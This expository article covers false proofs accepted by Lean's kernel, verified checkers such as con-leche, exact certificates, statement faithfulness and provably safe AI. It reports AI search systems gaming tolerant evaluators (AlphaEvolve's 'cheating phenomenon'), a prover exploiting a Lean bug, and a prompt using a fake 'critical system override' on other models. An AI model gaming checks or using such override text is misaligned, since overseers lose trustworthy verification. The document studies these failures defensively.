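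The bug in Bailey's program had been fixed only a week earlier. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the bug report. The Lean developer Joachim Breitner suggested instead that both bugs surfaced in the same month because AI models had become strong enough to find them. Openwall (2026) quotes de Moura's prediction that "this is going to keep happening".

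Daniel Selsam at OpenAI then helped Lean's developers by searching the kernel with an AI model specialised in cybersecurity. The first round led to six fixes. The 4.33.0 release notes of Lean (2026) class three of them as soundness bugs, one as a possible soundness bug and two as neither. Nanoda caught all six mistakes. The developers published a second postmortem on a further round in August, which found three more ways to prove False.

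One of the three involved the kernel's test for whether two expressions are equal. The test never reports unequal expressions as equal, but it misses some equalities, so it may confirm a = b and b = c but not a = c. To save time, the kernel grouped expressions it had found equal and then treated all members of a group as equal, including a and c. The result of a test therefore depended on which tests the kernel had already run, and a crafted proof could exploit the inconsistency. An OpenAI agent wrote two exploits, and nanoda rejected both.

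Nanoda did accept the false proof from another of the three faults. The kernel returned "no" when checking an expression's type, when it should have rejected the expression, so it skipped a later safeguard. The remaining fault was in Lean's runtime, which counts how many parts of a program are using each object in memory. The count could overflow on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, and the resulting memory corruption led to a proof of False. Kernels that don't use Lean's runtime were unaffected.

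| Fault in Lean's official kernel or runtime | Did nanoda share it? |
|---|---|
| Unchecked part of a nested data type (Collatz) | No, but the old version had a different bug |
| Three soundness bugs from the first OpenAI round | No |
| Equality answers that depended on earlier questions | No |
| Safeguard skipped after a wrong "no" | Yes |
| Overflow in the runtime's counter | No |

### A contradiction without a kernel bug

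The security company Trail of Bits made Lean's editor show its usual check marks beside a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, although the kernel was working correctly. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* traces the fault to a function that extracts part of a string. Lean has a logical definition of the function for proofs and a compiled version for speed. For a part extremely far beyond the end of the string, the logical definition returned an empty string and the compiled version returned the whole string. A proof that used both could conclude that an empty string equals a non-empty one.

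Such a proof has to use *native evaluation*, in which Lean runs compiled code and adds the result to the proof as an axiom. Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem, and here the list contained an extra one. The list also shows unfinished proofs in imported files, which the editor's check marks don't. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory error about three hours after the report and corrected the remaining disagreement within five days.

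For numerical certificates, native evaluation can be much faster than calculating inside the kernel, but it adds the compiler to the trusted base, along with every compiled function that stands in for a logical definition. Until version 4.33.0, Lean's floating-point numbers had no logical content, so the kernel couldn't calculate with them. The developers have since given them a logical model, which they tested against the machine's own arithmetic. The kernel can now check proofs about rounding without native evaluation, such as a proof that 0.1 + 0.2 isn't equal to 0.3.

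### Checking a proof from a stranger

Lean's manual distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are written to deceive the user or exploit bugs. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category. As of December, Breitner had still not seen an AI agent exploit a Lean bug without being asked to, but the precaution takes little effort.

For possibly malicious proofs, the manual recommends a tool called Comparator. The user writes the theorem statement in a trusted environment. Comparator builds the submitted project in a sandbox, which is meant to stop hostile code from reaching the rest of the computer, and exports the finished proof as data. Outside the sandbox, it replays the proof with Lean's kernel, an external checker or both, and confirms that it proves the theorem the user wrote.

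Running the kernel in a separate process blocks attacks that alter its memory during the build, which is why Hulin's bug couldn't get past Comparator. According to the Lean 4.32.2 release notes (2026), the bug behind the Collatz disproof could get past it because the flaw was in the exported proof itself. An up-to-date copy of nanoda would have caught this bug. Comparator's public website now runs nanoda by default and follows its updates daily.

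Some people proposed restricting metaprogramming so that nobody could submit such a proof. De Moura rejects this because an attacker can also write the stored proof files directly, so the kernel has to reject a bad proof wherever it comes from.

Paulson doubts that stored proofs and extra checkers help much. In Robin Milner's half-century-old design, only the kernel's inference rules can create an object of type "theorem", so proofs need not be stored for later checking. Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. For anyone who cares most about soundness, he recommends HOL Light or HOL4, whose kernels assume much less, or Candle, a formally verified version of HOL Light.

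Paulson wrote on July 30, just before the OpenAI searches. Nanoda has since rejected several false proofs that the official kernel accepted, which answers part of his objection. Those were deliberate tests, though, and nobody has reported an independent checker catching a false theorem that its author believed. His point about small kernels is stronger, because nested data types caused the Collatz bug and would not be in the kernel if Lean followed Isabelle's design. However, a stored proof lets users check a stranger's work on another machine with another program, and recheck it years later if a bug turns up.

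### Kernels with a proof of their own

A second kernel may have bugs too, so a more thorough remedy is to prove that a kernel accepts only good proofs. Breitner first tried a slightly different approach, a *verifying* checker that would justify each of its steps in a simpler logical system based on sets. If it accepted a proof, the user would have a set-theoretic argument for that particular proof, even if the checker had bugs elsewhere. Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* that the checker could process a sizeable part of Lean's mathematics library, Mathlib, but the bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use.

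Breitner then turned to a *verified* checker, for which a single proof covers everything the program accepts. This checker, con-leche, shipped with Lean in October 2026. Anthropic's Claude models wrote the kernel and its proof under Breitner's close supervision. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, calls it the first Lean kernel written in Lean and proven consistent.

The theorem about con-leche states that every collection of definitions and proofs it accepts has a model in set theory. The model interprets each type as a set and each expression of that type as an element of the set. A proof of a statement is therefore interpreted as an element of the statement's set. The model interprets False as the empty set, which has no elements, so con-leche can't accept a proof of False.

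The verified kernel is also fast. On the whole of Mathlib, about 2.5 million lines of code, con-leche executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel and finishes in about 100 seconds on eight threads. The verified checker for Marabou's proofs, by contrast, was far slower than the ordinary one. In November, people used con-leche to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

The theorem describes con-leche's source code, but Lean's compiler and runtime could introduce errors. To guard against these, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then proved with a tool called Aeneas that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. The Rust version, con-ron, uses a different compiler and runtime, and de Moura considers it very unlikely that both sets of tools contain the same bug.

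Lean 4.35.0 has a command that rechecks a project in a sandbox. In its strictest mode, the command runs nanoda, con-leche, con-ron, the official kernel and lean4lean, a kernel by Mario Carneiro whose verification was unfinished in October. It also runs a copy of the official kernel that stops if it detects memory corruption, instead of continuing with a possibly wrong answer.

### Is this circular?

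Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is consistent, although bugs in that kernel were the reason for writing con-leche. The check still provides protection, even though it looks circular. A programming mistake in con-leche could make it accept a false theorem only if the official kernel had also wrongly accepted the proof that no such mistake exists.

An attacker can shape the proof of a false theorem to exploit bugs, but has no control over the proof about con-leche, which is already finished and public. Anyone can recheck that proof with nanoda or another kernel. The argument would be much weaker if only con-leche had checked it, since a con-leche that accepted everything would accept that proof too. Some risk remains because an AI model wrote the kernel and the proof together, so rechecking with other kernels is worthwhile.

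However many times a proof is rechecked, we still have to assume that the underlying logic is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent system able to express ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. The proof about con-leche therefore assumes that the set theory in its model is consistent.

Thomas Hales (2026), whose proof of the Kepler conjecture took about 20 work-years to formalise, examines the safety of Lean's logic in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. He begins with Russell's paradox of 1901, about the set of all sets that don't contain themselves. Set theory avoids the paradox with axioms that don't allow such a set. In type theory, on which Lean is based, the definition of such a set is a syntax error.

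Hales reassures mathematicians used to set theory by citing a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner. The paper translates standard set theory into the type theory, and translates one version of the type theory into set theory with extra axioms for *inaccessible cardinals*, which are infinities too large to reach from smaller ones by the usual operations. A contradiction in that version of the type theory would therefore also give a contradiction in the extended set theory, which would surprise most mathematicians far more than another bug in a kernel.

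This assessment concerns the logic, but the faults of 2026 were in the programs. De Moura describes the Collatz bug as an implementation error, not a hole in Lean's theory. Breitner likewise thinks that people worried too much about the theory of nested data types, and that the complicated bookkeeping in the code was the more likely source of trouble. Con-leche's proof addresses both the logic and the program, since it connects a particular program to a model in set theory, but it leaves the processor, the compilers and Aeneas in the trusted base. A kernel also cannot check whether a theorem means what its readers think it means, which Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) lists first among the things to check.

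### How much does a second checker add?

Suppose the official kernel has a one-in-10,000 chance of accepting a wrong proof, written in good faith, because of a bug, and nanoda has the same chance. If the two chances were independent, the chance that both kernels accept it would be one in 100 million. Bugs that both kernels share would make that chance higher.

The table above lists seven soundness bugs, and nanoda shared one of them. If one in seven of the official kernel's failures also affects nanoda, both kernels will accept a wrong proof about once in 70,000 times. Adding the second kernel then makes a false acceptance about seven times rarer, instead of the 10,000 times rarer it would be if the kernels failed independently. Seven bugs are a very small sample, and they came from deliberate searches, so the true proportion could easily be several times higher or lower. The calculation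 mainly shows that even a modest overlap between two checkers makes a shared failure more likely than two independent ones.

An attacker has an easier task because they can use a different bug in each kernel. The Collatz disproof combined two such bugs. If an attacker has a 30% chance of finding a usable bug in each kernel, independently of the others, the chance of finding one in every kernel is 9% for two kernels and 2.7% for three. In practice, success with one kernel probably makes success with another more likely, because the attacker can use the same AI model on both and the same parts of the logic are hard to program correctly. Installing updates promptly helps because the attacker needs both bugs to be unpatched at the same time.

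Shared code weakens the protection further. Lean4lean had the Collatz bug too, because its treatment of data types is a port of the official kernel's. Con-ron follows con-leche's algorithm, so it guards against faulty compilers but not against a mistake in the algorithm or its proof. The five kernels that ship with Lean provide less protection than five independent designs would. A verified kernel and nanoda make a better pair than the official kernel and lean4lean, because they share less code and are likely to fail for different reasons.

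Extra checks on large proofs take a lot of computing resources. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture has about 500,000 lines, while Anthropic's AI-written proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million. The mathematician behind the blog Xena ran out of memory trying to compile the Fermat proof, and succeeded only on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. At least one Lean project has passed 50 million lines, and people are proposing libraries of more than a billion. De Moura acknowledges that the current way of running external kernels doesn't scale to projects this large. Lean's developers plan to add more compact proof files and to let external kernels recheck only what has changed.

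## What changes when an AI system finds the proof?

A certificate's validity doesn't depend on whether a solver or a language model proposed it. But AI systems search much harder than earlier programs, often with the check itself as their reward, so they are more likely to find invalid candidates that a faulty check accepts. They also write formal proofs, and often the statements to be proved, so the theorem that a proof assistant accepts may not be the one people wanted.

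### Optimising against a tolerant test

Suppose a check wrongly accepts one random candidate in a million. Someone who tries ten candidates will probably never notice the flaw, but a program that tries a hundred million will get about a hundred false ones past the check. If those score higher than the true ones, the program will return a false one as its best result.

Tolerances tend to give false candidates higher scores. Suppose a program has to make x as large as possible while keeping x² ≤ 0, and the check accepts violations up to 10⁻⁶. The only valid answer is x = 0, but x = 0.001 also passes because its square is 10⁻⁶, even though its error is a thousand times the tolerance. If the constraint is x⁴ ≤ 0, x can reach about 0.03.

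A strong search goes to the edge of the accepted range, where the score is highest, while a weak one might stop anywhere in it. A tighter tolerance reduces the error but doesn't remove it. With a tolerance of 10⁻¹², the first problem still allows x = 10⁻⁶. That looks like a discovery if the previous record was 0, but an exact check accepts only x = 0.

### How AlphaEvolve used the slack

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, searches in this way. A language model rewrites programs, an evaluator scores what each program produces, and the better programs go into the next round. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried it on 67 mathematical problems. They usually had it write search programs, each with a fixed time limit, so one call to the language model could yield a program that tested millions of candidates. According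 to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solution for 23 of the problems and matched it for 36.

Georgiev and colleagues also observed what they call a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited flaws in the evaluator instead of solving the problem. Some of these flaws arose because the evaluator checked a condition that must hold everywhere, such as positivity, only at selected points.

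Terence Tao, a co-author of the study, describes another case in his blog post *math discovery at scale* (2025). Paul Erdős asked whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. AlphaEvolve searched for a counterexample, a convex polygon in which every vertex has four others at equal distances from it. The first evaluator treated distances as equal if they agreed to high precision, and AlphaEvolve promptly put many vertices in almost the same place.

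If four points lie within 10⁻⁷ of one another, their distances from any fifth point differ by at most 10⁻⁷. So if two such clusters are far apart, every vertex has four others at nearly equal distances from it.

The researchers changed the score, dividing the error in the distances by the square of the polygon's shortest side. Dividing by the shortest side wouldn't have been enough. If a second point is at distance 1 from a vertex, and a third is a small distance s from the second, at right angles to the line between the first two, then their distances from the vertex are 1 and √(1 + s²), which differ by about s²/2. Divided by s, this error still shrinks to zero as the two points move together, but divided by s² it stays near ½. With the new score, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every vertex is equidistant from three others, which mathematicians already knew existed, but none in which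 every vertex is equidistant from four.

Other problems needed different repairs. In the moving sofa problem, the aim is to find the largest flat shape that fits around a corner in a corridor. If the evaluator checks the shape's position only at certain moments, the shape can pass through a wall between checks. So the evaluator counted only the parts of the sofa that provably stay inside the corridor at all times, and AlphaEvolve then rediscovered the best possible sofa.

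For a problem about points lying on lines, Georgiev and colleagues avoided rounding by using points with whole-number coordinates and lines with rational slopes. This made the test exact, but it excluded some arrangements that don't fit on a whole-number grid.

Georgiev and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve to look for seven infinitely long cylinders of radius 1 that all touch one another, so every two axes must be exactly 2 apart. To stop it from exploiting numerical errors with nearly parallel cylinders, they required all the contacts to lie inside a cube with sides of 100. In two hours it found an arrangement whose squared errors added up to about 10⁻²³, so each distance was within a few trillionths of 2. They treat this as a starting point for a rigorous proof. Other mathematicians had already used months of processor time to prove that such an arrangement exists.

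Tao recommends using exact or interval arithmetic, and scoring candidates by the worst case wherever a measurement is uncertain. Exact arithmetic can be too slow for millions of candidates, but the final result needs only one exact check. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) takes this approach to bound ω, the smallest exponent for which two n × n matrices can be multiplied in roughly n^ω steps. AlphaEvolve rewrote an optimisation program that ran in floating point for about five hours at a time. A separate program then rounded the solution to fractions and recomputed everything exactly, replacing each logarithm with a fraction that erred in the safe direction. If the result had depended on rounding errors, this check would have failed.

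The exact program needs testing too. *NeuralCert* (2026), a system that searches for extreme mathematical constructions and certifies them, includes a history of faults in its exact checker. All but one were silent disagreements between the floating-point and exact calculations. These didn't appear on small problems, so its developers found them only by running larger ones and comparing the two results.

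Exact arithmetic doesn't help if part of the evaluator is a language model. In one AlphaEvolve experiment, programs had to solve a logic puzzle by questioning cheaper models. A reader commenting under Tao's post quotes the winning question, which opened with a fake "critical system override" ordering the model to tell the truth.

### AI models that propose Lyapunov functions

*Global Lyapunov functions* (Alfarano, Charton and Hayat, 2024) trained transformers, the kind of network behind language models, to produce a Lyapunov function from a system's equations. Finding a Lyapunov function for a given system is hard, so the researchers made each training example by choosing a function first and then building a system for it, which is easy. For V = x² + y², for instance, the motion (−x, −y) heads straight for the origin and lowers V, while the motion (y, −x) circles the origin without changing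 V. Adding them gives a stable system in which x changes at the rate −x + y and y at the rate −x − y. The researchers varied both parts at random and simplified the resulting equations so that V couldn't be read directly off them.

| Test systems | Transformer | Best other AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial, solvable by existing software | 84% | 46% |
| Random polynomial, 2 to 5 equations | 10.1% | 2.1% |
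| Random non-polynomial, 2 or 3 equations | 12.7% | 3.5% |

The other tools score low partly because they are built for a different goal, stability in a limited region. Master's students in mathematics, who each had half an hour for three systems, solved 9.33% of 75 systems from the first row. The low rates on random systems are a poor measure of the model's skill because many of those systems are probably unstable, and an unstable system has no Lyapunov function.

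For polynomial systems, Alfarano and colleagues checked each candidate function with a sum-of-squares solver, whose floating-point answer is strong evidence but not yet a proof. For other systems, they searched numerically for violations and also used dReal, an SMT solver that works with intervals. dReal's guarantee covered only a ball around the resting point, although the function was claimed to work everywhere.

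When the researchers tested the checkers on functions known to be correct, neither rejected any. With a limit of ten minutes per function, dReal ran out of time on 17.4% and the sum-of-squares solver on 10.4%. The researchers counted such timeouts as failures, so the reported success rates may be too low. The test included no incorrect functions, so it can't show how often the checkers accept one.

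False acceptances would matter more once a model is trained on functions the checker has accepted. Adding 1,000 accepted functions that the model had predicted to its training data raised the success rate on random polynomial systems with up to five equations from 9.6% to 11.9%. If the checker wrongly accepted some functions, the same training would teach the model to produce more like them.

Some later systems divide the work differently. In *SLyM* (Fu, Li and You, 2026), a language model proposes only the form of the function, and a convex optimisation program then finds the coefficients. This avoids using the language model for numerical work, which it does badly, but the coefficients again come from a solver, so the finished function needs a rigorous check.

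*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) builds that check into the search. A language model proposes a Lyapunov or barrier function, and a program lists the inequalities it must satisfy. SMT solvers or Lean must then prove each one. If a proof fails, the model receives the counterexample or error message and tries again. On a benchmark of 105 problems, the system found and verified certificates for 81, compared with 63 when the model had only one attempt.

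The most important rule is that nobody may relax the inequalities to make them easier to prove. dReal allows a small tolerance δ when it searches for counterexamples. If it finds none, the inequality holds. If it returns "δ-sat", it has found only a point that is close to being a counterexample, which does not show whether the inequality holds. Such points always exist near a system's resting point, because V and its rate of change both approach zero there, so earlier studies often left out a small region around it. Cao and colleagues pass these cases to Lean instead.

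One of their examples shows how Lean can help. The state (x, y) starts within 0.6 of the origin and must never come within 1 of the point (2, 2). The language model proposed a way to steer the system together with the barrier function B = x² + y² − 1. (Cao and colleagues use the opposite sign.) B is negative on the starting states and positive on the unsafe ones, so it remains to show that B decreases wherever B = 0, which is on the circle x² + y² = 1. There,

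−dB/dt = 2x²/(1 + x²) + 2y²/(1 + y²) + (x²/5 − 7/5)xy + (2/5)(1 + cos x)y².

On the circle, x² and y² are at most 1, so the first two terms are at least x² and y² respectively, and their sum is at least 1. The size of xy is at most ½ and the bracket before it lies between −1.4 and −1.2, so the third term is at least −0.7. The last term is never negative. B therefore decreases at a rate of at least 0.3.

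None of the four SMT solvers settled this inequality. Two don't support cosines, dReal needs limits on the variables, and cvc5 ran out of time. An AI agent wrote a Lean proof on its third attempt. The agent could change the proof but not the statement, and an audit would have rejected any unfinished step or extra axiom. Of the 81 certificates, 22 contained at least one condition that SMT solvers alone couldn't settle. The system also accepts an inequality if an SMT solver reports that no counterexample exists, so users still have to trust the solver's code in those cases.

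### A proof of the wrong statement

In Cao and colleagues' system, a program writes the statements and the AI has to prove them without changing them. But people often let the AI write the statement as well. The kernel confirms that the proof proves the formal statement, but it can't compare that statement with the claim in the accompanying paper.

In a post on Xena, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard suggests questions to ask about AI-written Lean code before believing that it proves a theorem. The first is whether the Lean statement matches the informal one. Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right, stating that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. Lean compiles this statement even though it is false, since Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Buzzard's next question is whether the whole project compiles, which an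 outsider needs to test on their own machine.

OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers in October 2026 shows why the first question matters. About 290 of the theorems came with Lean code, but according to Buzzard, the code for around 38 of those didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main results, but a reader who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily have assumed it did.

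A statement that is too weak is more dangerous than one that is too strong, because it may be true and easy to prove. An overly strong statement is usually caught because it is false and nobody can prove it. The formal version of problem 124 in a list of Erdős's open questions was weaker than the question he had intended, and nobody noticed until Aristotle, an AI prover, found a trivial proof. An AI system rewarded for finished proofs will tend to find weak statements, much as AlphaEvolve found loose tolerances.

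### An audit of Lean benchmarks

Researchers test AI provers on collections of problems stated in Lean. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, checked five widely used collections and found many faulty statements. Their automatic checkers reported 4,833 findings in 13 versions of the collections, which contain about 10,000 problems in total. For 398 findings, the checkers also produced mechanical proof of a fault, such as a counterexample or a contradiction among the hypotheses.

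These numbers don't give an error rate, because most findings are only warnings, the same problem may appear in several versions, and one problem can cause several warnings. One collection, ProverBench, accounts for 208 of the 398 certified faults, mostly because it states problems as axioms. A prover can "solve" these problems by citing the axioms.

Division by zero caused the most warnings, 1,518. Lean gives every division a value, so it defines 2/0 as 0, and for natural numbers it also defines 2 − 3 as 0. These conventions are harmless to someone who knows them, but they can change what a statement means. For example, a safety condition that divides by a speed could hold automatically when the speed is zero.

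A statement also becomes worthless when its hypotheses are contradictory. One problem concerned the smallest period of a sequence, and its formal version assumed that no smaller number is a period. But zero is smaller, and it counts as a period because shifting a sequence by zero places never changes it. No sequence satisfied the assumption, so a prover could derive any conclusion from it.

Faulty problems can raise or lower a prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 problems certified as faulty and tested two provers on both versions. Neither prover solved any of the originals, but after the corrections one solved three and the other solved two. Strengthening statements that were too weak lowered the provers' scores.

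They also describe three proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 that relied on a bug in Lean's user-facing code. The bug, since fixed, made Lean report success although the kernel hadn't checked the theorem. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever the test accepts, so it could have led the model to these proofs even if the model had no notion of a bug.

Language models can help find bad translations, but they raise many false alarms. On 92 problems with known labels, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. Proof attempts can find errors more reliably. *Vero*, a benchmark in which AI agents build formally verified software, lets an agent submit a proof that a specification is impossible to satisfy. *Vero* (2026) notes that such errors can go unnoticed through compilation and human review until an agent attempts a proof. This method catches specifications that require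 too much, but not those that require too little.

### Can anyone guarantee a faithful translation?

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that no AI system can faithfully translate all mathematical writing into Lean. They imagine a textbook that lists polynomials with whole-number coefficients. For one of them, p, the book defines n as the smallest natural number for which p(n, x₁, …, x_k) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

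The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if such an n exists. For a single value of n, no program can decide in general whether the equation has a solution. A machine that could answer every such question could test n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, but if every equation had a solution, the search would never end. The translator's problem is therefore harder than the *halting problem*, the question of whether a given program ever stops, which no program can solve in general. Bastounis and colleagues extend the argument to problems of any level of difficulty.

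Lean may not catch the mistake. If p = x₁ + x₂ − n, for example, setting x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 always solves the equation, so the book's n doesn't exist. But Lean's function for the smallest member of a set returns 0 if the set is empty. A translation that uses this function gives n = 0 and r = 1, and Lean accepts the proof.

This result is correct, but useful translators are still possible. No program can handle every text correctly, just as no program can determine for every program whether it stops. People still prove that particular programs stop. Similarly, a translator could require a Lean proof that n exists before using the definition, and decline to translate if it can't find one. It would then be sound on this point but incomplete.

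A more practical difficulty is that no formal test checks whether a Lean statement means the same thing as the English original. If a translator replaces "odd" with "prime" in the sentence "there are infinitely many odd numbers", the result is still a true theorem with a valid proof. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) proposes a way to measure such errors. A translation is ε-faithful if, with probability at least 1 − ε, it is provably equivalent to a formal version drawn at random from those that competent mathematicians would accept. The definition is precise, but using it requires some formal versions that people have already judged correct.

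Bastounis and colleagues also show that Lean can accept a proof quite different from the written one. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². The model returned a valid Lean proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The theorem is true, but someone who saw only that the code compiled might think Lean had confirmed the original argument.

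Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down. At one step, the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives, but the closest Lean theorem needs five, which makes it weaker. At another, both the bound and the method differ. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code proves the main theorem, and they don't claim that the paper is wrong, but they argue that the code doesn't verify the paper's intermediate steps.

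### Is it enough to read the statement?

Jason Rute gave the usual answer to such worries a year earlier, in *Checking large AI generated projects* (2025). Rute argues that people shouldn't have to read every lemma and proof, since the purpose of a theorem prover is to spare them that work. They should read the main statement and the definitions it depends on, and leave the rest to software. Rute suggests copying the statement and definitions into a separate file, inspecting that file by hand, and using a tool to confirm that the finished project proves exactly what the file states. Comparator can do this last step, and its users also list the axioms they permit, according to Reservoir, Lean's package index.

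This works well when the statement is short and uses established definitions. Rute's example is a strong form of the prime number theorem, which an AI system called Gauss had just proved in Lean. Stating the theorem requires only one definition from outside Mathlib. It also works well for the barrier function above, since a reader can compare a few equations and two regions with the intended system in minutes. Long lists of numbers, such as a network's weights, aren't a serious obstacle, because a program can compare them with the original.

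The approach doesn't help someone who wants to reuse a step from the written proof, such as the Navier–Stokes bound with four derivatives, because they need a Lean proof of that step. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) describes a tool for Euclidean geometry that translates a proof piece by piece, so that automation doesn't hide gaps in the original argument. Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) objects more broadly that believing a result because Lean accepted it is an appeal to authority. That is a good reason for mathematicians to study the proof, but someone who only needs to know whether a machine can reach a dangerous state doesn't need to understand it, provided the statement is right.

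Long definitions are a greater problem. Buzzard describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that depends on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom Math has proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions determine what the theorem means. In November, Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the *sporadic groups*, the 26 exceptional cases in the classification.

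Buzzard considers Axiom's success in proving the statement by far the best evidence that the statement is correct. If the code had defined one of the sporadic groups wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false. But a definition that included too many groups would make the theorem weaker and easier to prove, so a proof is no evidence against that kind of mistake.

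Having another AI system do the reading hasn't solved the problem so far. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with other AI systems doing most of the faithfulness checks. Bastounis and colleagues quote a Lean user who examined one of the books. Meta had counted 56% of that book's target statements as formalised, but the user couldn't find one without a fatal error.

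Rute suggests testing long definitions with theorems instead, ideally ones that only the intended object satisfies. For a definition of a sporadic group, one could prove that the group is simple and has the right number of elements. An AI system can write these proofs because the kernel checks them, so a person has to read only the short test statements. Someone who understands the subject has to choose tests strong enough to exclude the likely mistakes.

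## What could such proofs establish about advanced AI systems?

People can already prove useful properties of the software and controllers around an AI system. They can prove much less about what a large neural network will do, and nothing about harms that nobody has defined. Some researchers still want to rely on proofs to make advanced AI safe. Rounding error is one of the easier problems for their proposals, because checking the proofs in exact arithmetic can remove most of it.

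### Two proposals

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that only mathematical proof can guarantee control over AI that is more capable than people. They want powerful computers, drones and DNA synthesis machines to carry out only programs and actions that come with a proof that they meet a human-written specification. Checking a proof takes little computation even when finding it was hard, so people could use proofs from an AI system they don't trust. They are right that in mathematics even the most powerful AI can't prove a false theorem, but in 2026 proof assistants accepted some false theorems until their developers fixed the bugs.

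Proponents of provably safe AI want neural networks to discover algorithms and other tools to turn those algorithms into ordinary code with a proof attached. They don't expect to verify the networks themselves. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a toy example in which an automated tool examined a network that had learned to add numbers and wrote Python code that does the same job. The researchers then used the verification language Dafny to prove that the code adds all numbers correctly, not just those in the training data. The proof covers the code, not the network, so people would have to run the code in place of the network to benefit from it.

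*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes a more general framework with three parts. A *world model* describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces evidence, ideally a proof, that the system meets the specification in the world model. The guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm, as Martinez Suñe stresses in reply to a critic who thought the approach depends on failure rates of zero.

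A warehouse robot illustrates the three parts. The specification is that the robot never touches a person while moving. In the world model, the robot travels at 1 metre per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, and nobody moves faster than 3 metres per second. The robot therefore needs half a second and 0.25 metres to stop, in which time a person can cover 1.5 metres. If the robot brakes whenever anyone comes within 1.75 metres, it will have stopped by the time they can reach it. This proof holds whatever neural network plans the robot's route.

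Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10. Ordinary testing and automated attacks are in the lower half. A strong guarantee needs at least level 8, where testers can calculate how much of the system's possible behaviour they haven't covered. Level 9 is a sound limit on the probability of failure, and level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read. They consider level 9 sufficient for formal proofs, since a few hundred lines of human-written code can check such a proof.

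### Where numerical certificates enter

A detailed world model is often too complicated to use in a proof, so engineers replace it with a simpler one. They then have to prove that the simpler model includes every behaviour of the detailed one, usually by bounding the difference between the two. Interval arithmetic or exact fractions keep rounding errors from making the bound false. But no calculation can show that the robot's brakes are worn. If they slow it by only 1 metre per second squared, it needs 3.5 metres to stop instead of 1.75.

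Most numbers in a specification are limits, such as a collision probability below one in a million. A solver with a tolerance may accept a system that slightly exceeds the limit, but an exact check would reject it. Some of the specifications that Dalrymple and colleagues consider also contain neural networks trained to recognise concepts that are hard to define. A checker can confirm what such a network outputs, but not whether it has learned the right concept.

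Most certificates are used in the verifier. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the plan of a British research programme, lists barrier functions, branch and bound, certificates from SMT solvers, and *supermartingales*, the counterpart of barrier functions for systems with random behaviour. Suppose a function V is never negative, is at least 1 on every unsafe state, and has an expected value that never increases from one step to the next. A system that starts where V = 0.001 then has at most a 0.1% chance of ever becoming unsafe.

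If the solver's errors allow the expected value to rise by 10⁻⁹ per step, the limit over a million steps becomes

0.001 + 10⁶ × 10⁻⁹ = 0.002,

or 0.2%. An exact check would catch the increase, and the user could accept the weaker limit or repair V.

Errors in the world model build up over time too. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model with at most an ε chance of being wrong at each step. A proof that the system is safe for n steps in the model then gives a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ that it is safe in reality. If ε is one in a million, this lower bound falls to about 37% after a million steps. The user can calculate the solver's error and reduce it by computing with more digits, but has to estimate ε from experience with the real system.

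### What became of the programme

Dalrymple launched the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which has committed £59 million to it. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could run safety-critical systems under mathematical guarantees. The organisers hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

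Ammann, who has since taken over as director, published a new plan in May 2026. It gives two reasons for the change: AI had progressed faster than expected, and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA moved £18 million from training specialised AI models to building general tools for modelling and proof. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary AI models would soon have many of the abilities the specialised ones were meant to provide.

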